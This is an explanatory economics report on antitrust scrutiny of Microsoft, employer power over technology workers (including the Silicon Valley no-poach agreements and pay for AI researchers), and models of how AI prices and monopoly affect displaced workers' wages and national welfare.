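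Other authorities already have some powers over Microsoft. Windows has been subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act since 2023, and since 2024 Germany's competition authority has been able to prohibit certain practices across Microsoft's whole business.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent several of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information, with questions about Microsoft's licensing on rival clouds and its bundling of AI and security products with Windows and Office. The CMA is examining largely the same issues, but American authorities would generally have to prove a violation in court before forcing Microsoft to change its terms.

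### Whether AI is weakening established software firms

Many investors worry instead that AI will destroy the market power of software companies. In early February 2026, shares in software firms fell sharply after Anthropic released additions to its Claude Cowork agent for legal, sales and other office work.

AI could hurt these firms by making software cheaper to write, which helps new competitors and lets customers build their own tools. It could also reduce the number of people who need software. Suppose a company pays $39 a month for Microsoft 365 E3 for each of its 1,000 employees, and AI lets it cut 100 jobs. Microsoft loses $3,900 in monthly revenue. To make up for that, it would have to sell the company Copilot, at $30 a month each, for 130 of the remaining 900 employees, or about 14%.

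In January 2026, Microsoft was far from that level, with 15 million Copilot subscriptions sold to businesses, or about 3% of its 450 million paid business users. Owning the office package evidently wasn't enough to make most customers pay for the assistant. But the figure leaves out people who used only the free AI features, and it predates the E7 package.

Rivals have also found business customers. The CMA listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for companies alongside Copilot as tools already becoming commonplace. It added that technology companies had never had a better opportunity to develop new productivity software. This is evidence that Microsoft has not yet shut competitors out of workplace AI.

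A rival's success in AI assistants doesn't necessarily threaten Microsoft's older products. An assistant that writes a report still needs the company's files and email, and at many companies Microsoft's software stores both and controls who can see them. Competition could therefore make Word less valuable and access to those files more valuable. Some of Microsoft's competitors told the CMA that they already faced limits on connecting their products to its software. AI developers may also supply Microsoft rather than replace it. Microsoft has, for example, offered Anthropic's models in Copilot since September 2025.

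Microsoft's pricing shows little sign of competitive pressure so far. It raised the price of its main office packages in July 2026, five months after investors lowered their valuations of the whole industry. A company that expected to lose customers would be more likely to cut prices, though Microsoft may also be trying to earn what it can before better alternatives arrive.

The threat may be more serious for server software. Companies often stay with Windows Server because rewriting old programs for Linux, a free alternative, costs too much. If coding agents make that work cheap, the license fees that disadvantage AWS and Google today will affect fewer customers. In proposing to designate Microsoft, the CMA provisionally judged that the company's power will last at least five years despite such changes. That is a long forecast, given how much coding agents have improved in a single year.

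## Whether large technology firms hold down pay as employers

A firm with power over its customers doesn't necessarily have power over its workers. Nvidia's dominance may even help its engineers, because high chip prices give Google, Amazon and OpenAI a reason to design their own chips, which takes people with the same skills.

### Concentration among employers

One way to look for employer power is to apply the HHI to hiring. *Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum, 2018) did this with job advertisements from CareerBuilder.com, whose listings equaled about 35% of American vacancies, treating each occupation in each commuting area as a separate market. The average HHI across more than 8,000 markets was above 2,500, then the US agencies' threshold for high concentration.

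Azar and colleagues found that a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of employer concentration was associated with a 5% fall in posted wages. But a local slump can reduce both wages and the number of companies hiring, even if no employer has the power to hold down pay. So they predicted each market's concentration from the same occupation's concentration in other areas, which a local slump doesn't affect. The estimated fall then grew to 17%. A nationwide drop in demand for an occupation could still distort this figure.

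Other estimates are much smaller. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, found that going from the median to the 95th percentile of concentration lowers wages by 2.6% on average. For the quarter of workers who find it hardest to change occupations, the loss is 7.3%.

These results are weak evidence about technology jobs. *Concentration in US Labor Markets* (Azar, Marinescu and colleagues, 2020), which used broader vacancy data, found that 60% of markets were highly concentrated but had only 20% of employment. A Roosevelt Institute map of the CareerBuilder data shows unconcentrated markets only in the largest metropolitan areas, where many technology jobs are. Posted wages also leave out stock, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay. Companies that have secretly agreed not to recruit each other's staff are still counted as competitors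 when concentration is measured from job advertisements.

### The gap between what workers add and what they earn

*Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) directly estimates markdowns for American manufacturing plants. It compares the markups implied by labor and by materials, as Devesh Raval's study of manufacturing does, but treats the gap between them as a sign of power over workers.

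If 1% more materials raises a plant's output by 0.6% and materials cost 46% of revenue, the formula gives a markup of about 1.3 (0.6 / 0.46). If 1% more labor raises output by 0.3% and wages are 15% of revenue, it gives 2 (0.3 / 0.15). The labor figure is about 1.53 times the materials figure, so the last worker adds about 1.53 times the wage to the plant's revenue.

Yeh and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.53, which means a worker gets 65 cents of the last dollar he or she brings in. This corresponds to an elasticity of labor supply (e) of about 1.9.

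The estimate has the same weakness as the markup studies. If automation had lowered the effect of labor on output from 0.3% to 0.25% without the researcher noticing, the correct ratio in the example would be only 1.28.

Yeh and colleagues found that American manufacturers' power over their workers fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. This pattern fits the timing of the fall in labor's share better than the rise in markups does, although Deb and colleagues found roughly stable employer power in their model. Manufacturing employs only about 8% of American workers, and the study by Yeh and colleagues doesn't cover software or cloud companies. They also take no position on where employers' power comes from.

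Local labor market concentration is an unlikely source of any power large technology firms have to hold down pay. Rinz (2019), in *Labor Market Concentration, Earnings Inequality, and Earnings Mobility*, found that this concentration generally declined between 1976 and 2015.

### What happens to pay after a merger

Mergers offer another test because they can suddenly reduce the number of local employers. In *Mergers and Acquisitions, Local Labor Market Concentration, and Worker Outcomes*, Arnold (2021) followed about two million American workers whose employers merged between 1999 and 2009. Only about 37% of people who change jobs stay in the same narrowly defined industry, so Arnold's measure of concentration also counts employers in other industries that workers often move to.

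Workers at merging firms earned 2.1% less than similar workers elsewhere when the merger raised local concentration, but their pay was stable when it didn't. In the 5% of markets where mergers raised concentration most, pay also fell by about 3.3% at firms that had not merged. That fall is hard to attribute to new management at the merged firms.

Arnold estimates that local concentration lowers American wages by 4% to 5%. The effect was slightly larger in the late 1980s, so local concentration can't explain the fall in labor's share. Employers could still have gained power in other ways, such as through weaker unions or agreements that stop workers from changing jobs.

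Pay can fall after a merger for reasons other than employer power. In Canada, Arnold, Milligan and colleagues found that workers lost income mainly because they moved to employers that suited them badly.

Mergers may lower pay more when workers have skills that only a few employers need. Healthcare Dive describes a study of American hospital mergers between 2000 and 2010. Where the mergers greatly increased concentration, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8% less after four years than they otherwise would have. Mergers between employers of people who design AI chips or train very large models could have a similar effect on their pay.

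Arnold's data include California and Washington state, where many of the largest technology firms have their headquarters. But the main results combine all industries, so they don't show whether technology workers lose more or less than others.

### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

The best direct evidence about technology workers comes from secret agreements not to compete for another company's staff. From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar each had at least one such agreement.

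Technology companies often recruit by "cold calling", which means contacting people who work elsewhere and haven't applied for a job. In *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive...*, the U.S. Department of Justice set out who had agreed to what:

| Companies | In place by | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | Neither would cold-call the other's staff |
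| Apple and Google | 2006 | Neither would cold-call the other's staff |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | Neither would cold-call the other's staff |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google would not cold-call Intuit's staff |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | Neither would cold-call the other's staff |

Senior executives ran these agreements, and several companies kept "do not call" lists. The agreements covered all jobs and locations and had no end date. Gibson's *Policy Brief* (2021) quotes emails in which Apple's Steve Jobs asked Google's Eric Schmidt to stop a recruiter from approaching Apple's staff. Schmidt apologized and said the recruiter would lose her job within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

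Such agreements can lower pay even for employees who don't want to leave. Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 and a rival company calls with an offer of $110,000. The engineer can take it or use it to ask for a raise, and colleagues who hear about it can ask for one too. Without the call, they might never learn what other companies would pay them.

The Justice Department filed a civil case against six of the companies in September 2010 and settled it at once. The settlement barred them for five years from making any agreement that restricted recruiting. They admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had affected wages, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*. The department brought no criminal charges, but in 2016 it said it would prosecute such agreements in future.

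Employees sued seven technology firms in 2011 over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel, then accepted one of $415 million (*In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, Koh 2015). Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had already paid $20 million. The larger settlement would pay the 64,466 people covered an average of about $5,770 each. Together, the payments came to 14% of the $3.07 billion that the employees' side said the agreements had cost them.

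### How much pay the agreements cost

Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimated that the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6%. The data came from Glassdoor, where workers report their pay. Gibson compared full-time employees of the eight companies with employees of other firms in the same industries, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, and adjusted for differences between jobs and employers. Salaries at the eight companies were lower while the agreements lasted but had caught up by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower, although the data on them are much less complete.

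An expert for the employees counted 109,048 affected people, with total earnings of $52 billion. If that was 5.6% less than they would have earned under competition, they lost about $3.1 billion. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* estimates the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years. The companies paid back about a seventh of the total loss.

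Gibson's data begin in 2007, when most of the agreements were already in place, so the study compares the years of collusion with the years after. If Apple and Google raised pay after 2009 because their businesses were booming, the method would wrongly count those raises as a recovery from collusion. The estimate could also be too low, because Amazon and Microsoft may have been able to keep their own staff with lower pay when other employers paid less.

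The 5.6% measures only the power over pay that the agreements added to what the companies already had. If e was 10 before the agreements, each company paid its staff 91% of what they added to revenue. A 5.6% pay cut would lower that to 86%, equivalent to an e of about 6.

Even so, the result is striking, because many economists would have expected these educated workers, in a region full of other employers, to be among the hardest to underpay.

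A merger can legally have the same effect as a promise between companies not to recruit each other's staff. Arnold points out that a group of animation studios agreed to pay $160 million to settle claims that they had made such a promise. Disney now owns two of those studios, Pixar and 20th Century Fox Animation, so it could lawfully stop them from competing for each other's animators.

### The bidding for AI researchers

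Many technology companies now compete openly for AI researchers. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some of them signing payments of up to $100 million. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

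One argument is that companies base these offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, which makes the number of bidders very important. If a researcher would add $200 million to Meta's profits, $100 million to OpenAI's and $60 million to Google's, Meta only has to offer slightly more than $100 million. If OpenAI agreed not to bid, slightly more than $60 million would be enough. A company can therefore pay someone a very large sum and still keep much of the profit that person adds.

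Few employers compete for workers with certain skills. A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training general-purpose models from scratch.

Job turnover is better evidence of competition than pay. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures 宁 cites. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for work at Google, left for Anthropic, and that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing she was leaving the lab. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. These moves suggest that e is high for such people, so their employers have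 little power to hold down their pay.

Companies compete for AI researchers who are not stars, too. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that one Chinese researcher's pay tripled to 3 million yuan a year, or about $420,000, after changing employers. A raise that large also suggests that researchers who stay in their jobs may earn far less than another company would pay them.

### Stock pay and shared profits

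Some AI companies pay nearly everyone well. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $107,000 per worker each month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Stock made up $1.1 billion of this, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026).

Anthropic's staff costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which shows how labor's share can fall at a company that pays very high wages. The drop doesn't show that Anthropic underpays its staff, because revenue also has to cover computing, and the last person hired may add much less than the average employee.

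Nvidia's stock pay came to $4.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, equal to about 6% of its operating income. That averages about $130,000 for each of its roughly 36,000 employees. The figure values the shares at their price when Nvidia granted them, so many employees gained far more as the share price rose.

Employees usually receive such shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave. An engineer who would give up $600,000 of shares won't move for a $50,000 raise unless the new employer replaces the shares. Stock can therefore give workers part of a firm's profits and also make it harder for them to leave. The no-poach agreements reduced stock bonuses much more than salaries, perhaps partly because companies had less need to use stock to keep staff when they didn't expect rivals to recruit them.

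*Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline and colleagues, studied profit sharing more broadly by comparing American firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with those whose applications it initially rejected. When a patent was valuable, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar it generated. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the pay distribution, and pay for new hires didn't rise. Successful firms therefore share their rents mainly with workers who would be costly to replace.

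### Contractors, data labelers and junior staff

Gibson's estimate covers only regular full-time employees, but technology companies also depend on people who work for their contractors. In March 2019, Google used about 121,000 temporary and contract workers, compared with 102,000 full-time employees, according to The New York Times.

Contract workers are less likely than employees to share in a company's profits. In a 2017 study of German employers, Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that wages fell by 10% to 15% when firms moved jobs such as cleaning and security to outside contractors. It is unclear whether the same happens to contractors at AI companies, but firms that pay their own staff the most probably have the strongest incentive to save money this way.

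Some data labelers work for outsourcing companies rather than for the technology firms themselves. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labeled disturbing text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. That fee also had to cover managers, offices and other costs, so the gap between the fee and the workers' pay isn't a markdown. The workers may have earned little because Sama had the power to hold down their pay, or because other local jobs paid no better. Schubert and colleagues' results suggest that employer power does the most harm to people with few alternatives, but their data cover the United States, not Kenya.

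Some junior staff do well. In China, doctoral interns in the most sought-after AI jobs can earn 5,000 yuan a day, according to 智能涌现. Two years earlier, doctoral interns averaged 10,000 yuan a month. Ordinary junior programmers have a harder time. If AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, people who have one may be more afraid to leave, which would give their employers more bargaining power even if no company had gained market share.

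### Deals that hire a start-up's leaders

Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection and Nvidia did with Groq. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, and $2.4 billion in one with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025.

These deals can make a start-up's leaders rich while leaving other employees with little. Suppose a buyer would pay $1 billion for a whole start-up. An engineer who owned 0.1% of the shares would get $1 million. If the buyer instead spends $600 million on pay packages for 20 people and $400 million on a license fee, and the start-up passes $300 million of the fee on to its shareholders, the engineer gets $300,000. If the start-up keeps the fee and later fails, the engineer may get nothing. 宁 warns that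 ordinary employees' stock options can become worthless in this way.

When a large firm hires a start-up's leaders, the outcome for the other employees depends on the terms of the deal. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers but not most of its staff. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and said every employee would share in the proceeds.

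These deals could either weaken or strengthen competition for workers. A start-up that loses its leaders may stop bidding for talent, which leaves researchers with one fewer possible employer. But the chance of a large payment encourages people to found start-ups, which then need staff. The people hired through these deals also don't necessarily stay. Noam Shazeer, whom Google brought back through the Character.AI deal, left again in 2026, 新智元 reports.

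Nobody seems to have measured how these deals affect pay. They involve too few people to affect the pay of ordinary programmers in a large city, but they could affect pay in a narrow specialty. The Justice Department's inquiry into the Groq deal may show whether such deals can escape merger review. If they can, officials may never examine their effect on workers.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining or starting a competing business for some time after they leave. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them. A federal court in Texas struck it down in August, before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The agency can still challenge individual employers, but otherwise limits on non-competes come mainly from state law.

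California has refused to enforce noncompete clauses against employees since the nineteenth century. Apple and Google therefore couldn't have used them to stop engineers from moving between the two companies, which helps explain why they secretly agreed not to recruit each other's employees.

Other states are less protective. In Washington, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, a 2019 law voided noncompete clauses only for employees below an earnings threshold, which did little for highly paid engineers. In 2025, Florida let employers enforce such clauses against many high earners for up to four years. An AI researcher's bargaining power can therefore depend on where the job is, even if the same companies want to hire that person.

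### From technology workers to everyone else

The evidence shows that large technology firms held down their own employees' pay in the late 2000s, probably by about 5% to 6%, when they agreed not to recruit from each other. It doesn't show that they still do. Recent evidence suggests that firms compete strongly for AI researchers. Employer power over the pay of contractors and data labelers is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

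The claim that these firms' power as employers lowers pay across the economy is only an inference, and any such effect would be small. If a million technology employees who earn $300,000 each would earn 5.6% more under full competition, they lose about $17 billion a year, or 0.05% of US income. By comparison, labor's share fell by 1.8 percentage points in the latest year alone.

The studies of mergers and manufacturing plants suggest that employer power does lower other workers' pay. But the employers in those studies are mostly factories, hospitals and other local businesses, and more competition in chips, cloud computing or office software wouldn't give their workers other employers to choose from.

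## What cheaper AI would do to wages

The price of AI can affect wages even where no employer has power over its staff, because AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. Economists' models differ on whether the workers AI replaces gain or lose when its price falls. The result depends mainly on whether employers would keep some of those workers if AI cost somewhat more.

### When AI and workers are interchangeable

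Suppose AI can do a clerk's work as well as a clerk for $20 an hour. No employer will pay a clerk more than that. If clerks earned less, employers would hire them instead of buying AI until their pay rose to $20. A clerk's hourly wage therefore equals the price of an hour of AI work. If a monopolist charged $30, clerks would earn $30, and competition that brought the price back to $20 would cut their pay by a third.

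Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build this idea into a model of a whole economy with three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, which includes translators and customer service staff. The second group, which includes software architects, can build AI or work elsewhere. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Its pay rises in line with total output.

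The table shows the simplest version of the model, which leaves out the third group. This version has as many clerks as engineers, and one engineer can build enough AI to do the work of four clerks.

| $ billion | Before AI | Competing AI suppliers | AI monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' pay | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Engineers' pay | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI supplier's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |

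In the model, competing suppliers sell AI at cost. One engineer can produce enough AI to do the work of four clerks, so replacing one clerk costs a quarter of an engineer's pay, and clerks have to accept that wage. The monopolist makes less than half as much AI as competing suppliers would, which keeps both the price of AI and clerks' pay almost 40% higher. Wages are measured by the goods they can buy, so clerks are better off under the monopolist even after any effect on consumer prices.

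In this example, competition raises labor's share of income from 90% to 100% but lowers clerks' pay from $35 billion to $25 billion. A policy that restores labor's share can therefore still hurt workers whose tasks AI takes over.

In the model, retraining doesn't narrow the pay gap. If some clerks become engineers, engineers' pay falls, but so does the cost of building AI, and clerks' pay falls with it, so engineers still earn four times as much as clerks. The clerks who switch gain because they now earn an engineer's pay.

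### Taxing the monopolist's profit or lowering its price

A government could leave the monopolist's price alone, tax its profit and give the money to clerks. The tax wouldn't change the price, because a firm that keeps 40% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. But the tax might not raise enough to make up for the clerks' lost earnings. In the table, clerks earn $15 billion less than before AI, and the monopolist's whole profit is $12 billion.

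The monopolist's profit falls furthest short of workers' lost pay when AI is barely good enough to compete with them. The monopolist then sells little AI and makes little on each sale, but the lower price already reduces every clerk's pay. If one engineer's AI did the work of only 1.2 clerks, clerks would lose about $2.2 billion and the monopolist would earn $0.2 billion. If it did the work of nine, clerks would lose $23 billion and the monopolist would earn $29 billion, so a tax of about 80% on that profit would cover the clerks' losses. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit exceeds the lost pay once one engineer's AI does the work of about 5.9 clerks.

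Until then, the government also has to tax engineers. This is always possible in the model, because engineers gain more than clerks lose.

The government could instead cap the price of AI at the competitive level. Output would rise to $125 billion, and a 25% tax on engineers, transferred to clerks, would bring clerks back to $50 billion and leave engineers with $75 billion. Under the monopolist, bringing clerks back to $50 billion would leave engineers with at most $69 billion, even if the government took almost all the profit. Both groups are therefore better off with a lower price and transfers than with a high price and a profit tax.

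This result holds only if the transfers are actually made. Without them, a price cap leaves clerks with $25 billion instead of $35 billion. The result also depends on the model's assumption that taxes on pay don't change how much people work. The price cap requires $25 billion in taxes on engineers, compared with about $3 billion if a profit tax covers most of the cost. If each extra dollar of tax on pay reduced output by 30 cents, the loss would roughly cancel the $6 billion gained by ending the monopoly.

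A price cap or a profit tax would also reduce the reward for developing AI. The model takes AI's productivity as given, so it can't show how much either policy would slow progress.

### How high a price worker protection would justify

A monopolist's markup on AI protects workers as a tax on AI would, except that the monopolist keeps the revenue. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how large that markup would be if a government set it to benefit the public.

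Lehr and Restrepo consider 525 American occupations and suppose that, in each one, AI can do the work for half of what workers cost. They calculate that a monopolist interested only in profit would at first add a markup of about 32%. If the work used to pay $100, AI would cost $50 to supply and sell for about $66, and people still doing the work would also earn about $66.

A government that cared equally about people's welfare and about keeping their pay stable would choose a markup of 7% in the lowest-paid occupations and less than 1% in the highest-paid. In this example, the price would be between $50 and $53.50. Pay would fall by almost half, but the gain to buyers of the work would outweigh the loss. The best markup would then fall to zero as workers moved to other occupations.

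The markup is so small partly because protecting low-paid jobs is a poor way to help low-income households. Cashiers' households, for example, are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, since many cashiers live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

The 7% depends on how much weight the government gives to stable pay, and Lehr and Restrepo chose that weight themselves. The figure is less reliable than their broader finding that even a government concerned about displaced workers would want a much lower price than a monopolist would charge. Restrepo also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, although advice to charge less than the most profitable price doesn't obviously serve an AI developer.

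### When a higher price brings no jobs back

In the models so far, a high AI price hurts consumers but protects the workers AI would replace. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes conditions under which a high price hurts those workers too.

In the main model, a country buys AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one sector can make their products either with skilled and unskilled workers or with skilled workers and AI, but can't mix the two methods. Once they adopt AI, all their unskilled workers have to find jobs in the other sector, which doesn't use AI. Machines also take over whole tasks in the task model of automation, but in this model the supplier sets the machine's price.

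The table gives illustrative costs for one unit of a product. Each firm charges 1.5 times its unit cost.

| | Workers only, before AI | Workers only, after other firms adopt AI | AI at a $3 fee | AI at a $5 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labor | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Unskilled labor | $10 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| AI | $0 | $0 | $3 | $5 |
| Unit cost | $14 | $11 | $7 | $9 |
| Consumer price | $21 | $16.50 | $10.50 | $13.50 |

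The old method gets cheaper after other firms adopt AI because the displaced workers crowd into the other sector, where their pay falls.

If the AI supplier raises its fee from $3 to $5, AI is still cheaper than the old method, so no firm rehires anyone. But the consumer price rises from $10.50 to $13.50. Displaced workers have already lost pay because of AI, and now what they still earn buys less. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

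A higher fee can still help displaced workers by shrinking the AI-using sector, which sends some skilled workers to the other sector. If employers there need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, as a clinic needs both nurses and cleaners, the added skilled workers increase demand for unskilled ones. Displaced workers' pay could then rise by more than consumer prices. If employers there can easily substitute one kind of worker for the other, the higher fee hurts both groups.

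### Why the supplier charges almost as much as firms will bear

In the example, a firm would go back to using workers if the fee rose above $7, because AI would then cost more than the old method. The supplier usually does best by charging just under that limit.

Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on the AI-using sector's products, so when prices rise, they buy fewer units but spend the same total. At a $3 fee, the supplier receives 43% of what firms spend on production. At $7 it receives 64%, and above $7 it receives nothing. The supplier would charge less than $7 only if higher fees reduced the country's income so much that the lost spending outweighed the supplier's larger share.

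The supplier can also charge a fixed fee for access, like an annual license. The fee makes running a firm more expensive without changing the cost of producing another unit, so fewer firms survive and consumers have fewer products to choose from.

A firm that gives up AI avoids both fees, so a higher access fee lowers the most that the supplier can charge for use. Write F for a firm's other fixed costs, φ for the access fee, and ε for the percentage by which a firm's sales fall if it raises its price by 1%. The limit is:

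highest usage fee = unit cost of the old method × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1/(ε−1)) − cost of skilled labor used with AI

With ε at 3 and no access fee, the limit is $11 − $4, or $7. An access fee equal to half of the firm's other fixed costs lowers the limit to $11 × (1/1.5)^(1/2) − $4, or about $5.

Suppose a regulator caps the usage fee at $5 but leaves the access fee uncapped. The supplier can then add an access fee equal to half of firms' fixed costs without losing any customers. Unit cost falls from $11 to $9, but the number of firms falls by a third. If wages and incomes stay the same, the loss of choice offsets consumers' gain from lower prices, so the cap doesn't benefit them. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators have to consider both fees.

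The limit on the AI supplier's usage fee also rises with displaced workers' pay. If government help moved these workers into better jobs and raised the cost of the old method from $11 to $12, the supplier could raise its fee from $7 to $8. Displaced workers would still earn more, but consumers would pay for part of that improvement through higher prices. This is a reason to combine help for displaced workers with lower AI fees.

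### Adding up the gains and losses

Athey and Scott Morton compare a country's welfare, or real income, with and without AI by multiplying three terms:

welfare ratio = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(ε−1)) × (new income ÷ old income)^(1 + α/(ε−1))

α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI. The first term measures lower production costs, the second measures the variety lost to the access fee, and the third measures the change in national income after AI fees are paid abroad. The exponent in the third term is greater than 1 because higher income also supports more firms and therefore more variety.

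The following example is illustrative and sets α at 0.4 and ε at 3:

| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, compared with 1 before AI | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Access fee | None | Half of other fixed costs |
| National income, compared with 1 before AI | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Cost term | 1.227 | 1.043 |
| Variety term | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Income term | 1.024 | 0.976 |
| Welfare ratio | 1.26 | 0.94 |

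Cheap AI makes the country 26% better off than it was without AI, and expensive AI makes it 6% worse off. More than half of the difference comes from production costs. Each firm that adopts expensive AI saves money, given what the others do, but firms don't take into account that their payments leave the country or that adoption lowers other people's wages.

These figures describe the country as a whole. If displaced workers' incomes fell by 30% in both cases, their real incomes would be about 14% below the pre-AI level with cheap AI and 33% below it with expensive AI.

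The expensive case is extreme. Under the limit described above, firms would accept both fees only if the old method had become about 10% more costly than before AI, perhaps because skilled pay had risen. If the old method's cost hadn't changed, unit cost with AI couldn't be higher than about 0.816. At that maximum, the cost and variety terms would cancel, and welfare would be 0.98. The supplier would take the entire benefit of the technology, and the country would be left with only the loss of income. Displaced workers would be 30% worse off.

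The model describes ways in which high AI prices can do harm, but Athey and Scott Morton haven't fitted it to data, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm those prices do today.

### If the profits stay in the country

The assumption of a foreign supplier is realistic for most countries but not for the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based. In the expensive case above, the access fees alone equal about 4.4% of national income. Restoring welfare to its pre-AI level would take about 5%, so the two fees together would almost certainly be enough if residents received them.

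Who receives the profits matters, though. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that their assumption also roughly describes a country whose AI profits stay at home but don't reach most people. A displaced worker who owns no shares pays the same high prices wherever the shareholders live. But a government can tax domestic profits much more easily than a foreign supplier's. A country that imports its AI may therefore have to rely on lower prices, whereas the United States could use a profit tax.

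In Jackson and Kanik's model, monopoly reduces total output even when all the profit stays in the country. But clerks gain from the high price in that case, so profits leaving the country can't be the only reason the two models differ on displaced workers.

### If firms adopt AI gradually

The models differ most in whether they assume that firms adopt AI completely or not at all. In a simpler model by Athey and Scott Morton, firms can adjust their mix of AI and workers. A higher AI price then usually helps workers whom AI has hurt, because firms employ more of them. But if AI is so cheap that it has replaced many skilled workers too, the industry using it employs mainly unskilled workers, and a higher price hurts them by shrinking the industry.

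AI adoption is gradual across the economy, even if each firm either adopts fully or not at all. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, more productive firms adopt first and others follow as AI gets cheaper. Suppose 100 firms use AI and a higher fee makes 10 of them switch back to workers. Some jobs return, but the other 90 firms charge their customers more. Whether displaced workers gain on balance depends on how many firms are close to switching back.

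A high price for AI probably does more to delay job losses than to reverse them. A firm that hasn't yet adopted AI can keep its staff, but one that has reorganized its work would have to hire and train people again. None of these models includes that cost.

The protection also weakens over time. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4% of workers leave occupations exposed to AI each year, so about a third of the original workforce has left after ten years. As they leave, the monopolist faces less competition from human workers and raises its markup from 32% at first to 50% in the long run. Because consumers then pay more to protect fewer people, a high price is worth tolerating for workers' sake only in the first few years, if at all.

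### If several firms sell AI

These results about high prices all assume a single supplier, but about a dozen companies compete to sell AI models, and their prices have already fallen steeply. Lehr and Restrepo extend their model to several equal suppliers that each choose how much to sell. Their formula gives an initial markup of about 16% with two suppliers and about 8% with four, compared with 32% for a monopolist.

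With four suppliers, the price of AI that replaces low-paid workers is already close to what the government would choose. Cutting it further would bring consumers little extra benefit, while displaced workers would still lose pay. The case for pushing prices down is therefore stronger where one firm dominates than where several compete.

Competition among model developers doesn't remove a markup earlier in the supply chain. If the developers all pay Nvidia's prices for chips, directly or through a cloud company, those prices become part of all their costs. Athey and Scott Morton note that one bottleneck can keep prices high for final users.

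While chips are scarce, lowering their price mainly moves money from chip companies to their customers, so it might not affect wages at all. If the available chips can do the work of a million clerks, a price cut doesn't change how many clerks employers still need, so clerks' pay is unlikely to change. Competition would affect their pay only when it led to more AI, through new factories or chips that do more with the same manufacturing capacity.

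## What competition has done in practice, and who gained

The market for AI models shows most clearly what competition does to AI prices, because so many companies have entered it. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, or about half each year.

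Competition is only part of the reason prices have fallen. Better chips and algorithms make models cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would usually pass on part of that saving. But the number of developers offering the best model available at some price also rose from two to eight in three years, which wouldn't have happened under a monopoly.

### Why two estimates of the price fall differ

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a much faster fall than the OECD does. Their study for the research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

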